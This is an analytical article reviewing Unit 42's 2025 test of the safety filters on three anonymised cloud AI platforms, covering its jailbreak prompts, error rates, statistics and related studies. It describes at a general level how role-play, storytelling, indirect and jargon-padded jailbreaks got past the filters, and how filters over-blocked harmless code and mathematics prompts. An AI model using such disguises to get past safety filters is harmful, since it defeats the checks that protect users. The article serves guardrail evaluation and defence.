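# Unit 42's 2025 comparison of the guardrails on three cloud AI platforms

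## What Unit 42 tested and how

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares the safety filters that three major cloud platforms supply with the large language models (LLMs) they host. LLMs are AI systems that answer written prompts with text. Companies that build chatbots or coding assistants often rent one from a cloud platform, with the filters included. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, sent the same 1,123 prompts (1,000 harmless and 123 harmful) through all three platforms and counted what the filters blocked and what they let through.

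Unit 42 finished testing before 10 March 2025 and published the results in June. They were out by 17 June, when Bud Ecosystem's *A Survey on LLM Guardrails* (2025) cited them. A news feed that carried the report lists its authors as Yongzhe Huang, Nick Bray, Akshata Rao, Yang Ji and Wenjun Hu. A provider can change its filters without changing the model behind them, so the results describe the platforms as they stood in early 2025.

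### Guardrails, alignment and the two kinds of error

A guardrail is a filter outside the language model that checks prompts or answers and can block them. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an academic survey of such filters, similarly defines them as external defences that monitor and control what passes between user and model. Input filters check the user's prompt before it reaches the model, and output filters check the model's answer before it reaches the user.

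Alignment is training, done before the model is used, that makes the model itself behave as intended, for example by refusing harmful requests. A model refusal occurs when an aligned model declines to answer and no filter has stepped in. Users may not be able to tell a refusal from a block by a filter, but anyone testing filters has to. If a harmful prompt gets past the input filter, the model may still refuse it, and the output filter may still block any answer the model gives.

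Filters make two kinds of error. A false positive is harmless content that a filter blocks, such as a programmer's question about what "kill switch" means in software, blocked because of the word "kill". A false negative is harmful content that a filter lets through, such as a request for help with a fraud disguised as a short story. Unit 42 counts errors separately for input and output filters, so a harmful prompt that passes the input filter is a false negative for that filter even if the model then refuses to answer. Neither error rate means much alone. A filter that blocked everything would have no false negatives, so the test needed harmless prompts as well as harmful ones.

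The study covers filters against policy violations (such as hate speech, violence and instructions for crime) and against attempts to manipulate the model. It leaves out the platforms' checks on factual accuracy. Unit 42 says it ran the harmful prompts twice on each platform, once with only the input filters on and once with only the output filters on, to see what each set of filters could do alone.

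### The platforms, their settings and the model

Unit 42 calls the three systems Platform 1, Platform 2 and Platform 3 and does not identify the companies that run them. It says this keeps readers from bringing assumptions about particular providers to the results. Anonymity also avoids singling out one vendor in a ranking by a company that sells its own protection. It hurts buyers most, because they learn that the platforms differ a great deal (the input filters blocked anywhere from 0.1% to 13.1% of harmless prompts) but not which one they are using. A vendor with a good explanation for a bad score cannot give it publicly, and outsiders cannot rerun the test on systems they cannot identify. Some other testers name the platforms, as Wavestone does in *Benchmark of AI guardrails solutions*.

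On every platform, Unit 42 turned on all the safety filters and set each adjustable one to its strictest level, which is often labeled "Low" for low tolerance of risk. Unit 42 wanted to give each system its best chance of catching harmful content. This also means that no vendor can blame a missed attack on a filter that the testers had left off or turned down. Customers who keep the default settings should expect fewer harmless prompts blocked and more harmful ones missed than in these results, but the study does not indicate how large the differences would be.

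The comparison between platforms is also weakened because each has only one pair of error rates, measured at its strictest setting, and the three vendors' strictest settings may not be equally strict. Platform 3's 13.1% false positive rate may come from a poor detector, or equally from a decent one that customers can set more strictly than the others. Testing each platform at two or three settings would have distinguished between these explanations.

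Unit 42 used the same language model with all three sets of filters, so differences between platforms should come from the filters. This was probably the best decision in the design, because models differ in how readily they refuse, and a platform with a cautious model would otherwise have seemed to have good filters.

Unit 42 does not name the model, though, and the results for the output filters depend heavily on it. An output filter can only catch harmful text that the model produces, so a model that refuses nearly everything tests the filter much less than a more compliant one would. Unit 42 also does not give the sampling settings, which control how much a model's answers vary between runs, or say whether it ran each prompt more than once. By contrast, Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), whose benchmark *JailbreakBench* supplied the harmful prompts, name every model they test, remove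 the randomness from its answers and fix their length so that others can repeat the work.

### The harmless prompts

The 1,000 harmless prompts came from four existing datasets: short wiki-style questions, mathematics problems, Python code and prompts for fine-art photographs. Unit 42 added edge cases with words that look alarming out of context, such as a request to explain the history of the War on Drugs. A thousand prompts is enough to detect an error rate well under 1%, and the subjects are varied enough to show whether a filter has trouble with a particular subject.

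Unit 42 does not say how many prompts came from each dataset or how many were edge cases, which makes the overall false positive rate hard to interpret. A filter that blocks one in five mathematics questions and nothing else would have a false positive rate of 5% if mathematics made up a quarter of the set, and 10% if it made up half. A company whose users mostly ask about code needs the rate for code, but cannot calculate it without the number of code prompts. Unit 42 later sorts the wrongly blocked prompts into code review, mathematics, wiki and image generation, but gives no separate count for the edge cases, which it added to test how well the filters handle context.

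Unit 42 could have used harder harmless prompts. Chao and colleagues pair each of their 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. For example, they pair a request to plan a charity fraud with a question about past cases of charity fraud. A filter that reacts only to the topic will fail on such pairs. Most of Unit 42's harmless prompts are far from any forbidden topic, so a low false positive rate on them is a minimum requirement and gives little evidence of how the filter would treat a crime novelist or a security researcher.

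### The harmful prompts

All 123 harmful prompts are jailbreaks, written to get a model to produce content it is meant to refuse. Each is a single-turn attack, contained in one message. This makes the test simple to run and score but leaves out attackers who work towards a request over several messages. Unit 42 took the prompts from JailbreakBench. It describes its source as 300 prompts, from which it chose the 123 that human evaluators had judged successful.

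The JailbreakBench paper describes the 300 differently. Chao and colleagues present one collection of that size, which they built to test judges, the programs that decide whether a jailbreak attempt has worked. It holds 200 jailbreak prompts, each with a model's answer, and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. If Unit 42 used this collection, as the human ratings suggest, it chose its 123 prompts from 200.

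Unit 42's count of 123 successful prompts is also slightly off. Three experts rated each of the 200 prompts and answers, and Chao and colleagues took the majority vote as the truth. They do not print the number of successes, but the error rates they give for the judges fit 110. (For example, miss rates of 5.5%, 9.1%, 10.9% and 12.7% are 6, 10, 12 and 14 out of 110.) Unit 42 may have used a looser rule, such as counting a prompt if any one rater called it a success. The data would allow this because the benchmark's documentation, copied in Ecosyste.ms' *JailbreakBench*, lists each rater's label beside the majority's. The discrepancy means that "successful" is a little generous for about a tenth of the set, but it hardly matters for the input filters, because a harmful request is still harmful if it once failed to get an answer.

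Starting from attacks already known to succeed keeps weak attempts out of the test, so a block is some evidence that a filter works. But because the set leaves out failed attacks, it cannot be used to estimate what share of real attacks would get through. Treating it as a sample of everyday attacks would make the filters look worse than they are.

Chao and colleagues generated 160 of the 200 prompts on Vicuna, an older open model that is easy to jailbreak, with no filter in front of it. In their main tests, one well-known jailbreak template worked for 90% of harmful requests on Vicuna and for none on Llama-2, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. A prompt that beat Vicuna may fail against a newer model or be easy for a filter to catch, which would make the defence look stronger than it is. Chao and colleagues similarly warn that replaying prompts found against an undefended model gives only a lower bound on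 what the worst attacker could achieve, because a real attacker would tailor the prompts to the defence. Unit 42's misses are likewise best read as the minimum that a determined attacker could get past the guardrails.

Unit 42 used public prompts, which let others check the work, at least in principle (Unit 42 does not list the 123 it chose), and keep testers from inventing attacks to suit their own expectations. But vendors can see the prompts too. The *JailbreakBench* page on Hugging Face, where anyone can download the data, was last updated on 26 September 2024, more than five months before Unit 42's cut-off date, so a vendor could have trained its filters on these prompts or blocked them one by one. Something similar seems to have happened with models before. One automated attack in the benchmark had worked on GPT-3.5 for 47% of harmful requests, but its success rate on the GPT models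 fell to about 5% after Chao and colleagues released the prompts. They thought safety patches were the likely cause.

A later study, Young's *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (November 2025), measured how much familiar prompts might inflate a filter's score. It ran 1,445 prompts through ten guardrail models, which are language models trained to label content as safe or unsafe. Of the prompts, 1,300 came from public datasets, including JailbreakBench, and 145 were new. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which had the best overall score, classified 91.0% of the public prompts correctly and 33.8% of the new ones. The smallest drop was 6.5 percentage points, for an IBM model that classified only 56.2% of the public prompts correctly.

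These gaps partly reflect the mix of prompts. About 500 of Young's public prompts are harmless, while nearly all of the new ones are harmful, so a model that lets almost everything through scores far better on the public set even if it has memorised nothing. Young's published rates are detailed enough to compare results on harmful prompts alone. Qwen3Guard-8B still falls steeply on these, from about 90% caught to about a third. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B has a reported gap of 26 points, but it catches roughly a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set, so its gap comes almost entirely from the harmless ones. The new prompts are also few, and Young wrote them in styles expected to get past the models. Young also cannot show that the models had seen the public prompts in training; the new ones may simply be harder.

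None of the ten was a commercial filter, because the vendors' terms of service restrict adversarial testing, so the size of the drop is not an estimate for Platforms 1 to 3. Their filters could still do very well on published attacks and badly on new ones, and Unit 42's test, as described, included no new attacks for comparison.

Unit 42's account of its harmful prompts is not quite consistent. It says it selected them from JailbreakBench, but later mentions role-play prompts that "we crafted" and malicious requests that "we hid" in invented scenarios. If its researchers did rewrite the prompts, the human ratings no longer apply to them, and there is less reason to worry that the prompts were public. Loose wording is a more likely explanation. Half of the 200 JailbreakBench prompts came from a method in which one language model rewrites requests until another complies, which typically produces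 role-play. Unit 42 also describes a plain request with a string of unrelated jargon attached, which looks like the output of a second automated method in the same collection. Unit 42 could settle the question by publishing its list of prompts.

### The publisher's commercial interest

Palo Alto Networks sells its own AI security products. According to Palo Alto Networks (2026), one of them, Prisma AIRS, intercepts and inspects prompts and answers in real time, which is much the same job the filters in the study do. The company was promoting a new component of Prisma AIRS on 9 June 2025, the same month the study came out, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Corporate Blogs*. Unit 42 points readers to the company's products at the start and end of the report, but it tested none of them.

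Finding gaps in built-in filters helps to sell an additional filter. This commercial interest doesn't show that the counts are wrong, and some of them weaken the sales case. Platform 2's input filters, for example, blocked 91% of the harmful prompts and 0.6% of the harmless ones. The interest matters more when judging what Unit 42 chose to leave out. Unit 42 recommends Prisma AIRS but did not run it on the same 1,123 prompts, which would have shown whether the product does any better than Platform 2.

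## What the input filters blocked and missed

Platform 3's input filters blocked the largest number of harmful prompts, but only two more than Platform 2's. They also blocked 131 harmless prompts, compared with six for Platform 2. Platform 1's filters blocked almost no harmless prompts but missed nearly half of the harmful ones. The table gives Unit 42's counts with every filter at its strictest setting. Unit 42 gives no measure of uncertainty, so the intervals are calculated from the counts.

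| Platform | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 (false positives) | 95% interval | Harmful prompts blocked, of 123 | 95% interval | Harmful prompts let through (false negatives) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 (0.1%) | 0.02–0.6% | 65 (53%) | 44–61% | 58 |
| 2 | 6 (0.6%) | 0.3–1.3% | 112 (91%) | 85–95% | 11 |
| 3 | 131 (13.1%) | 11–15% | 114 (93%) | 87–96% | 9 |

Two of Unit 42's percentages for Platform 3 differ from these. It says the platform blocked 92% of harmful prompts, though 114 of 123 is 92.7%. It also gives the false positive rate as 14.0% in one place and 13.1% everywhere else. The 13.1% figure is right, because the breakdown by category adds up to 131 blocked prompts.

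### How much could be chance

With a different selection of 123 harmful prompts, each count could easily have come out a few higher or lower. The table uses Wilson intervals, which Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend for tests of this size. Over many repeated tests, about 95% of such intervals would contain the filter's true block rate. If a filter blocks k of n prompts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the ends of the interval are

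(p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n).

For Platform 1's 65 of 123, this gives 0.528 ± 0.087, or 44% to 61%. The simpler textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), is unreliable when p is near zero. For Platform 1's single wrong block in 1,000, it gives a range of −0.1% to 0.3%, which includes impossible negative rates.

The uncertainty is probably somewhat larger than the table shows, because the formula treats the prompts as independent. Chao and colleagues used only three attack methods to make the 200 jailbreak prompts in their collection, and 50 of the prompts share one template. A filter that recognises the template may catch all 50. Bowyer and colleagues show that intervals are too narrow when they ignore such groups.

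Even so, Platform 1 clearly detects fewer of these attacks than the other two. The results don't show a difference in detection between Platforms 2 and 3. Because both saw the same prompts, the fairest comparison uses only the prompts that one blocked and the other missed. If the filters were equally good, which platform missed each of these prompts would be a coin toss. Unit 42 does not say how many misses the two platforms share, but the most lopsided possibility is that Platform 2 missed all nine prompts that Platform 3 missed, plus two more. Two coin tosses match half the time, so even this case would be no evidence of a difference.

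Repeating the test might also change the counts by as much. Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, ran 2,332 messages through a commercial fraud and bullying filter three times, and 3.2% got a different decision in at least one run. At that rate, the decision would change for about four of Unit 42's 123 harmful prompts.

The difference in false positives is far too large to be due to chance. Platform 3 blocked about 22 times as many harmless prompts as Platform 2, and the ratio would still be more than eight if Platform 3's true rate were at the bottom of its interval and Platform 2's at the top.

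Platform 1's lead over Platform 2 on harmless prompts is much less certain. The other two platforms allowed the one prompt that Platform 1 blocked, so Platforms 1 and 2 disagreed on seven harmless prompts, six of them blocked by Platform 2. Seven coin tosses would give a split at least that uneven one time in eight. Platform 2 has the best record of the three on these prompts because it detected about as much as Platform 3 and wrongly blocked hardly more than Platform 1.

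### Which harmless prompts the filters blocked

The only prompts that Platforms 1 and 2 wrongly blocked were requests to review code. Platform 3 wrongly blocked 131 prompts: 95 mathematics questions, 25 code reviews, 6 wiki-style questions and 5 image prompts. Unit 42's summary singles out code review, the only category wrongly blocked on all three platforms, but mathematics questions made up 95 of the study's 138 wrong blocks.

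The rate for each category depends on its size, which Unit 42 does not give. If each category had 250 prompts, Platform 3 would have blocked 38% of mathematics questions, 10% of code reviews and about 2% of the rest. Platform 2 would have blocked 2.4% of code reviews, four times its overall rate. The real split may be different, but Platform 2's rate for code reviews must be above 0.6%, because all six of its errors were code reviews, which made up only part of the 1,000 prompts. A company buying filters for a coding assistant can therefore expect a higher rate of wrong blocks than the overall rate.

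Unit 42 suggests that "code-related keywords or formats" set off the filters, perhaps because the filters misclassify ordinary snippets as exploits. The guess is reasonable, but Unit 42 did not test it. The example it prints is a long but harmless script that plots high-dimensional data in two or three dimensions. Resending the script with its functions and variables renamed would show whether particular words caused the block, and sending only part of it would show whether length mattered.

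Unit 42's only explanation for the blocked mathematics questions is Platform 3's strict setting. It describes some of them as simple, although the dataset it lists appears to consist of university-level problems, which are full of symbols. Some automated jailbreaks also contain long strings of odd characters, so a filter trained to catch them might react to any dense notation. That would explain both the blocked code and the blocked mathematics, but it is also only a guess.

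Other filters do better on code and mathematics, so these errors are avoidable. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes a research filter that tracks how signs of harm develop across a model's layers. It reports no false positives on a code benchmark or a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with any of the four models the filter ran on. *SelfGrader* (2026) includes similar checks on a wider range of research filters. Most had low false positive rates, but several were unstable from one benchmark to another, and one averaged 7.33% across four sets of harmless prompts. These benchmarks mostly contain short, self-contained tasks, which are probably easier than Unit 42's long scripts and university problems.

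The acceptable rate of blocked harmless queries depends on the service. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), a study of safety classifiers, says deployed systems often require a rate below 1%, and gives the example of a filter that could drive users away by blocking 10% of harmless queries. Platform 3 is well over 1% at its strictest setting. Platforms 1 and 2 are under 1%, although the top of Platform 2's interval is 1.3%.

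### Which harmful prompts got through

Unit 42 sorts the missed prompts into role-play (asking the model to act as a character), storytelling, and indirect requests that hint at the harmful content. Of the misses it lists, role-play made up 42 of 51 for Platform 1, 10 of 11 for Platform 2 and 7 of 9 for Platform 3.

The figure of 51 misses conflicts with Unit 42's count of blocked prompts. If Platform 1 blocked 65 of 123 prompts, it missed 58. Unit 42 does not explain the other seven, which could be of any kind, so role-play could account for anywhere from 72% to 84% of Platform 1's misses. If 51 is correct, Platform 1 blocked 72 prompts, or 59%, which would still leave it far behind the other two.

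Unit 42 concludes that role-play was effective at fooling the filters on all three platforms. The counts don't establish this, because Unit 42 does not say how many of the 123 prompts were role-play. If 101 were, Platform 1 would have missed about 42% of them (42 of 101) and 41% of the others (9 of 22), so role-play would have made almost no difference. If only 60 were, it would have missed 70% of them and 14% of the others, a large difference. A high share is plausible, since half of the source collection came from a method that tends to produce role-play, but Chao and colleagues do not label the prompts by style.

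The filters on Platforms 2 and 3 caught most of the role-play prompts. Platform 1 missed 42 of these prompts, so the test set held at least that many. Platform 2 missed 10, so it caught at least 32 of 42, or 76%. By the same reasoning, Platform 3 caught at least 83%. Role-play may still be harder to catch than a plain request.

The categories are also loosely defined. One prompt got past all three input filters, and Unit 42 describes it both as role-play and as part of a story. It doesn't say how it sorted such cases.

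Unit 42 thinks the disguises worked because the filters rely on matching keywords or explicit phrases. It did not test this either, and its harmless prompts provide some evidence that the filters don't simply react to single alarming words. Some of these prompts were edge cases that use such words innocently, and the two that Unit 42 prints are both general-knowledge questions. Of the harmless prompts, Platforms 1 and 2 blocked only code reviews, so they let through every general-knowledge edge case. A filter that reacted to single words would have blocked some of them. A filter that looks for longer phrases might not have, so the explanation could still be partly right.

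A direct test would need a known number of harmless prompts that contain alarming words. *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports such a test of its own filter, which wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless prompts of this kind in XSTest, a public collection. Unit 42 already had similar prompts, because the 100 harmless examples in JailbreakBench come from XSTest. Unit 42 could also have rewritten each missed attack as a plain request for the same thing. If the filters then blocked most of these requests, the disguise would probably explain the original misses.

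### What the rates mean when harmful prompts are rare

About one in nine of Unit 42's test prompts was harmful. The share is presumably far lower on most services. If only 100 of 100,000 prompts were harmful and the filters performed exactly as they did in the test, a larger share of the blocked prompts would be harmless.

| Platform | Harmful prompts caught | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts wrongly blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
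|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 47 | about 100 | about 35% |
| 2 | 91 | 9 | about 600 | about 13% |
| 3 | 93 | 7 | about 13,100 | about 0.7% |

Platform 3 blocks about 140 harmless prompts for every harmful one. It blocks roughly two more attacks than Platform 2, but also about 12,500 more harmless prompts. A moderator reviewing Platform 3's blocked prompts would have little chance of finding the real attacks.

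Platform 1 has the highest share of correct blocks partly because it blocks so little, and it misses 47 attacks, so the last column does not rank the filters. Its 35% is also based on a single wrong block in the test, and a second would have cut it to 21%.

The share of blocks that are correct is hd / (hd + (1 − h)f), where h is the share of prompts that are harmful, d is the detection rate and f is the false positive rate. If one prompt in 100 were harmful instead of one in 1,000, this share would rise to about 84% for Platform 1, 61% for Platform 2 and 7% for Platform 3. Tuzhykov makes the same calculation for the filter in *SITO*, which flagged 1.3% of harmless English messages. If one message in 100 were harmful, a cautious estimate is that 8% to 20% of the filter's flags would be correct, depending on the type of harm.

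Real traffic also has a different mix of prompts. If Unit 42's four categories were equal in size, Platform 3 would have blocked 4.8% of the prompts outside mathematics. At that rate, a service whose users never ask about mathematics would see about 4,800 wrong blocks in 100,000 instead of 13,100. Harmless prompts close to a forbidden topic could raise the number on any of the platforms. Tuzhykov's filter flagged none of 99 harmless messages on unrelated everyday subjects, but 5.8% of those made by lightly editing a harmful message until it was harmless. Tuzhykov advises platforms to measure false positives on their own traffic. A customer of these three could do that by running a sample of real prompts through the filters at the setting they plan to use and checking what gets blocked.

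## What the output filters and the model's own refusals stopped

Unit 42 reports that with the input filters off, the language model itself refused 109 of the 123 harmful prompts on each platform. That left 14 answers per platform for the output filters to catch. Platform 2's filters blocked 13, Platform 1's blocked 9 and Platform 3's blocked 8, and the rest reached the user.

| Platform | Model refusals | Output filter blocks | Harmful answers that reached the user | Catch rate on the 14 | 95% interval |
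|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 109 | 9 | 5 | 64% | 39–84% |
| 2 | 109 | 13 | 1 | 93% | 69–99% |
| 3 | 109 | 8 | 6 | 57% | 33–79% |

The catch rate is the fairest measure of an output filter, because the filter can act only on answers that the model gives. Dividing the blocked answers by all 123 prompts would give Platform 2's filters a rate of 11%, although they missed only one harmful answer. Unit 42 adds the model's refusals to the blocks and reports totals of 118, 122 and 117 prompts filtered, or 96%, 99% and 95%. These totals overstate the filters' effect, because a platform with no output filter would have scored 89% from refusals alone.

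Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) report in *0%, 45%, or 99%* that published tests commonly count a guardrail's blocks and the model's own refusals together. In one of their comparisons, a model behind one guardrail refused 100 of 100 harmful requests, and the same model behind another refused 91. The first guardrail produced 99 of the 100 refusals, and the second produced none of the 91. Testers can separate blocks from refusals without rerunning the test, because a guardrail's block message is fixed and they can search for it in their stored answers.

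The catch rate also depends on who judges whether an answer is harmful, and Unit 42 doesn't say who made that judgment or by what rule. Some of the missed answers sound borderline, such as a short story about a stock-market crime. Refusals, blocks and harmful answers account for all 123 harmful prompts, so no prompt is counted as getting a harmless answer, yet Unit 42 says elsewhere that the model may sometimes have given one.

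Models sometimes give harmless answers to harmful prompts. Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, tested a filter on a small model that answered 73% of harmful prompts without one. One of them read 40 of those answers, chosen at random, and found six harmless. If two of the eight answers that Platform 3's filters blocked were harmless, its catch rate would be six of 12, or 50%.

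### Why 14 answers cannot rank the platforms

The three intervals in the table overlap. They are Wilson intervals, as before, which Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations to stay reliable even for tests with only ten questions, so their width reflects how little data there is. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) presents a program for analysing small AI tests that reports no statistics for fewer than 15 cases.

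The identical count of 109 refusals suggests that the model gave the same answers on each platform, perhaps because Unit 42 removed the randomness or generated the answers once and reused them. If so, the coin-toss comparison used on the input filters also works here, and it helps a little. Platform 2's single miss was a plain request padded with jargon, which doesn't match any of the misses described for the other two. Platforms 2 and 3 therefore disagreed on seven answers, and Platform 2 did better on six of them. Chance alone would produce a split that uneven one time in eight. For Platforms 1 and 2 the split is five to one, which would happen by chance more than one time in five. Platforms 1 and 3 seem to share three of their misses, so the comparison doesn't favor either one.

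Platform 2's output filters may well be the best of the three, but a test would need many more unrefused answers to establish it.

### The conflicting counts of output blocks

Unit 42 also gives much lower numbers for output blocks in its main table of results for harmful prompts, which lists two for Platform 1, one for Platform 2 and none for Platform 3. Unit 42 calls these "very low blocking rates".

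| Platform | Output blocks, input filters off | Output blocks in the main table | Harmful answers, input filters off | Harmful answers, input filters on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | 13 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The most likely explanation is that the main table counts only what the output filters blocked after the input filters had removed most of the prompts, though this is an inference. The numbers fit this. Platform 1's input filters missed the most prompts, leaving the most for its output filters to check, while Platform 3's missed the fewest. If the explanation is right, Platform 3's zero may mean that no harmful answer reached its output filters.

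Unit 42's description of its method leaves this unclear. Neither its input-only run nor its output-only run would produce the main table's output column as explained above. But Unit 42 also says the column covers prompts that the guardrails "didn't catch" at input, which implies that both sets of filters were on. The main table alone makes the output filters look nearly useless, though on their own they blocked 30 of 42 harmful answers.

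A smaller conflict concerns harmless prompts. Unit 42 first says that Platform 2's output filters wrongly blocked two harmless answers, or 0.2%. It later says that they flagged only one answer, which was harmful, and blocked no "unquestionably benign answers". Unit 42 seems to have mixed up the harmless and harmful prompts in the later passage, because the blocks mentioned there, one for Platform 2 and two for Platform 1, match the blocks on harmful prompts in the main table. If so, the later passage doesn't account for the two harmless answers, and the 0.2% should stand.

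Either way the rate is low, but the test was easy because ordinary mathematics and code questions rarely get answers that look dangerous. Cognetti and Krishnamachari used harmless prompts that contain violent or alarming words, and their output filter wrongly blocked six of the 43 answers it checked. Unit 42 doesn't say whether the input filters were on during this part of the test. If they were, Platform 3's output filters never checked answers to the 131 harmless prompts that its input filters blocked.

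### How the layers combine

With input filters on, Unit 42 counted five harmful answers on Platform 1 and none on the other two. Platform 3's output filters let six harmful answers through on their own, but its strict input filters hid this. A customer who relaxed the input filters because they block so many mathematics questions would depend more on the output filters, and the combined result doesn't show how well those perform.

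On Platform 1, five harmful answers reached the user whether the input filters were on or off. If the output filters were running both times, seven of the 14 prompts got past the input filters; the output filters blocked two of these, and the other five produced harmful answers. The output filters would also have blocked the seven prompts that the input filters stopped, so using both layers would have been no better than using the output filters alone.

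It is unclear whether the output filters were on for that count. By Unit 42's definition of the input run, they were off. If so, they might have blocked some of Platform 1's five harmful answers in normal use. Unit 42 also contradicts itself on Platform 2, reporting both that the model refused or answered safely every time a prompt got past the input filters and that the output filters blocked one "genuinely harmful" answer.

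Platform 3's count of zero prompts getting past both its input and output filters may also be wrong. The one prompt that got past all three platforms' input filters was a role-play about covert location tracking. One of the six harmful answers that Platform 3's output filters missed came from a role-play on the same subject. If the two role-plays were the same prompt, the count should be at least one. But the source collection may hold more than one prompt on that subject.

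The input filters mostly blocked prompts that the model would have refused. Platform 3's filter blocked 114 prompts, and the model would have answered only 14 in the whole set, so at least 100 of those blocks duplicated a refusal. At least 98 of Platform 2's blocks and at least 51 of Platform 1's were also duplicates. The duplicate blocks are still useful to a customer who plans to switch to a more compliant model.

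Counting exactly one outcome for each prompt would have avoided most of this confusion. Cognetti and Krishnamachari report such a count for a setup that blocks the most suspicious prompts and checks the answers to doubtful ones. Of 720 harmful prompts, the input filter blocked 661, the model refused 12, the output filter blocked seven and the user got an answer to 40. They also calculated that without the output check, users would have got answers to 47 harmful prompts instead of 40, and the setup would have refused four of 250 harmless prompts instead of ten. The output filter blocked only about 1% of the harmful prompts, much as in Unit 42's main table, but here the figures also show that it checked just 36 answers to harmful prompts and passed 29 of them.

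### Do output filters fail when alignment is weak?

Unit 42 concludes that when the model's alignment was weak, output filters "often failed to detect harmful content". The evidence is that the filters missed harmful content in 12 of 42 chances to catch it, or 29%. Only one of the 12 misses was on Platform 2, and the 42 chances come from just 14 prompts, each counted once per platform.

The larger problem is that Unit 42 used one model throughout, so alignment never varied. That model refused 89% of attacks that human raters had judged successful in earlier use, so its alignment was hardly weak. "Weak" here can only mean that the model failed to refuse a particular prompt. An output filter has a harmful answer to catch only when that happens, so the claim means only that output filters sometimes miss harmful answers.

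With a more weakly aligned model, more harmful answers would reach the user even if the filters worked just as well. If a model answered 90 of the 123 prompts, roughly the share that Cognetti and Krishnamachari's model answered, and the catch rates stayed the same, about six harmful answers would reach the user on Platform 2, 32 on Platform 1 and 39 on Platform 3. The catch rates might change, though, and could even rise, because a compliant model may give blunter answers that are easier to recognise. Testing this would mean running the same prompts through a strongly and a weakly aligned model and comparing the catch rates. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, chose a weakly aligned model as their main one because a strongly aligned model leaves too few failures to measure.

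### Filtering inputs, outputs or both

*Choosing Where and How to Moderate* (Hu, Park and colleagues, July 2026) compares filter placements directly. The researchers, from Microsoft and the interpretability company Goodfire, sent 1,250 hand-written prompts to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with the platform's filters off and had people label every prompt and answer for harm. They then ran Microsoft's Azure AI Content Safety filter on the prompts and answers and worked out what the user would have received under each placement. About half of the prompts (618) and 46 of the answers were harmful.

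| Filters | Harmful answers shown, of 46 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 632 | Useful outcomes, of 1,250 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46 | 0 | 94% |
| Input only | 16 | 41 (6.5%) | 48% |
| Output only | 30 | 26 (4.1%) | 86% |
| Both | 12 | 65 (10.3%) | 46% |

Filtering both inputs and outputs let the fewest harmful answers through, and filtering only outputs kept the most useful answers. The large gap in usefulness comes partly from how Hu and colleagues define it. They count a refusal as useful if it responds to the particular request, for example by suggesting a safe alternative, but don't count a standard block message. The models gave harmless answers to 581 of the 618 harmful prompts, so an input filter that correctly blocked a harmful prompt usually lowered the usefulness score. For a company that puts no value on helpful refusals, the number of harmless prompts blocked is a better measure,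 and input and output filtering differ on it by 15 prompts.

The two layers complemented each other better here than they seem to have on Platform 1. Twelve harmful answers got past both checks, compared with about ten expected if the filter's misses on prompts and on answers were unrelated. Nine of the 46 harmful answers came from harmless prompts, which an accurate input filter would let through.

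Hu and colleagues found that Azure's output filter, set to a medium threshold, caught 16 of the 46 harmful answers, or 35%, a lower rate than for any platform Unit 42 tested. At the strictest threshold, where they also counted mildly harmful answers as harmful, their reported rates imply that the filter caught about two-thirds, but it also blocked 41% of all turns, and useful outcomes fell to 53%. Unit 42 used the strictest settings, which may have raised its output filters' catch rates in the same way. The prompts also differed, since Unit 42's were all jailbreaks.

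Hu and colleagues found the same ranking of filter placements with public data. They used 5,654 prompts from the ToxicChat collection, answers from GPT-5, and a different filter, and had language models grade the results. Filtering only outputs stopped 40 of 75 harmful answers, filtering only inputs stopped 59, and filtering both stopped 64. They also replayed two days of real traffic, about 150,000 prompts. Dropping the input filter and keeping the output filter led to roughly 52 fewer blocks and two more harmful answers, as counted by an automatic grader.

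Unit 42 doesn't recommend output filtering for every system. Filtering delays answers that would otherwise appear word by word. When an AI agent can take actions, a check on its final answer may come after the agent has already done harm.

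## How the study was received and what later comparisons found

Unit 42 concludes that guardrails block many harmful prompts but that their effectiveness "varies widely" between platforms. It calls Platform 2's configuration "more balanced" than Platform 3's. It advises calibrating thresholds carefully and continuing to monitor the filters, since strict ones hinder ordinary users and lenient ones let harmful content through.

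The test gives little evidence for that advice, because Unit 42 never changed a threshold. Platform 3 wrongly blocked 125 more prompts than Platform 2 but caught only two more attacks, which also fits poorly with a simple trade-off between strictness and usability. Other comparisons help show how much of the difference between filters comes from their settings and how much from some filters being better.

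### The response

The study seems to have drawn very little response. No cloud provider appears to have replied publicly, and nobody appears to have repeated the test or published a detailed critique. This is probably partly because Unit 42 didn't name the providers, so none of them had to defend its results. Unit 42 also shared the findings with the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, but any discussion there is not public.

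Aggregator sites mention the results briefly, and Bud Ecosystem's survey makes the most use of them. The survey recommends that companies run similar tests on their own systems. It repeats the finding about code questions but, like Unit 42's own summary, leaves out the mathematics questions.

One news feed's summary names the platforms as OpenAI, Azure and Google, but nothing in Unit 42's report supports this. A hasty reader could get the same impression from Bud Ecosystem's survey, which gives filters from those three companies as examples just before it describes the study. The comparisons below name products, but readers can't use them to identify Unit 42's platforms, even where the numbers look alike, because the dates, settings and prompts differ.

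### What happens when one filter gets stricter

In *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who work for the guardrail seller Enkrypt AI, argue that any attempt to reduce the share of harmful content a guardrail accepts must lead to more harmless content being rejected, slower answers or less useful ones.

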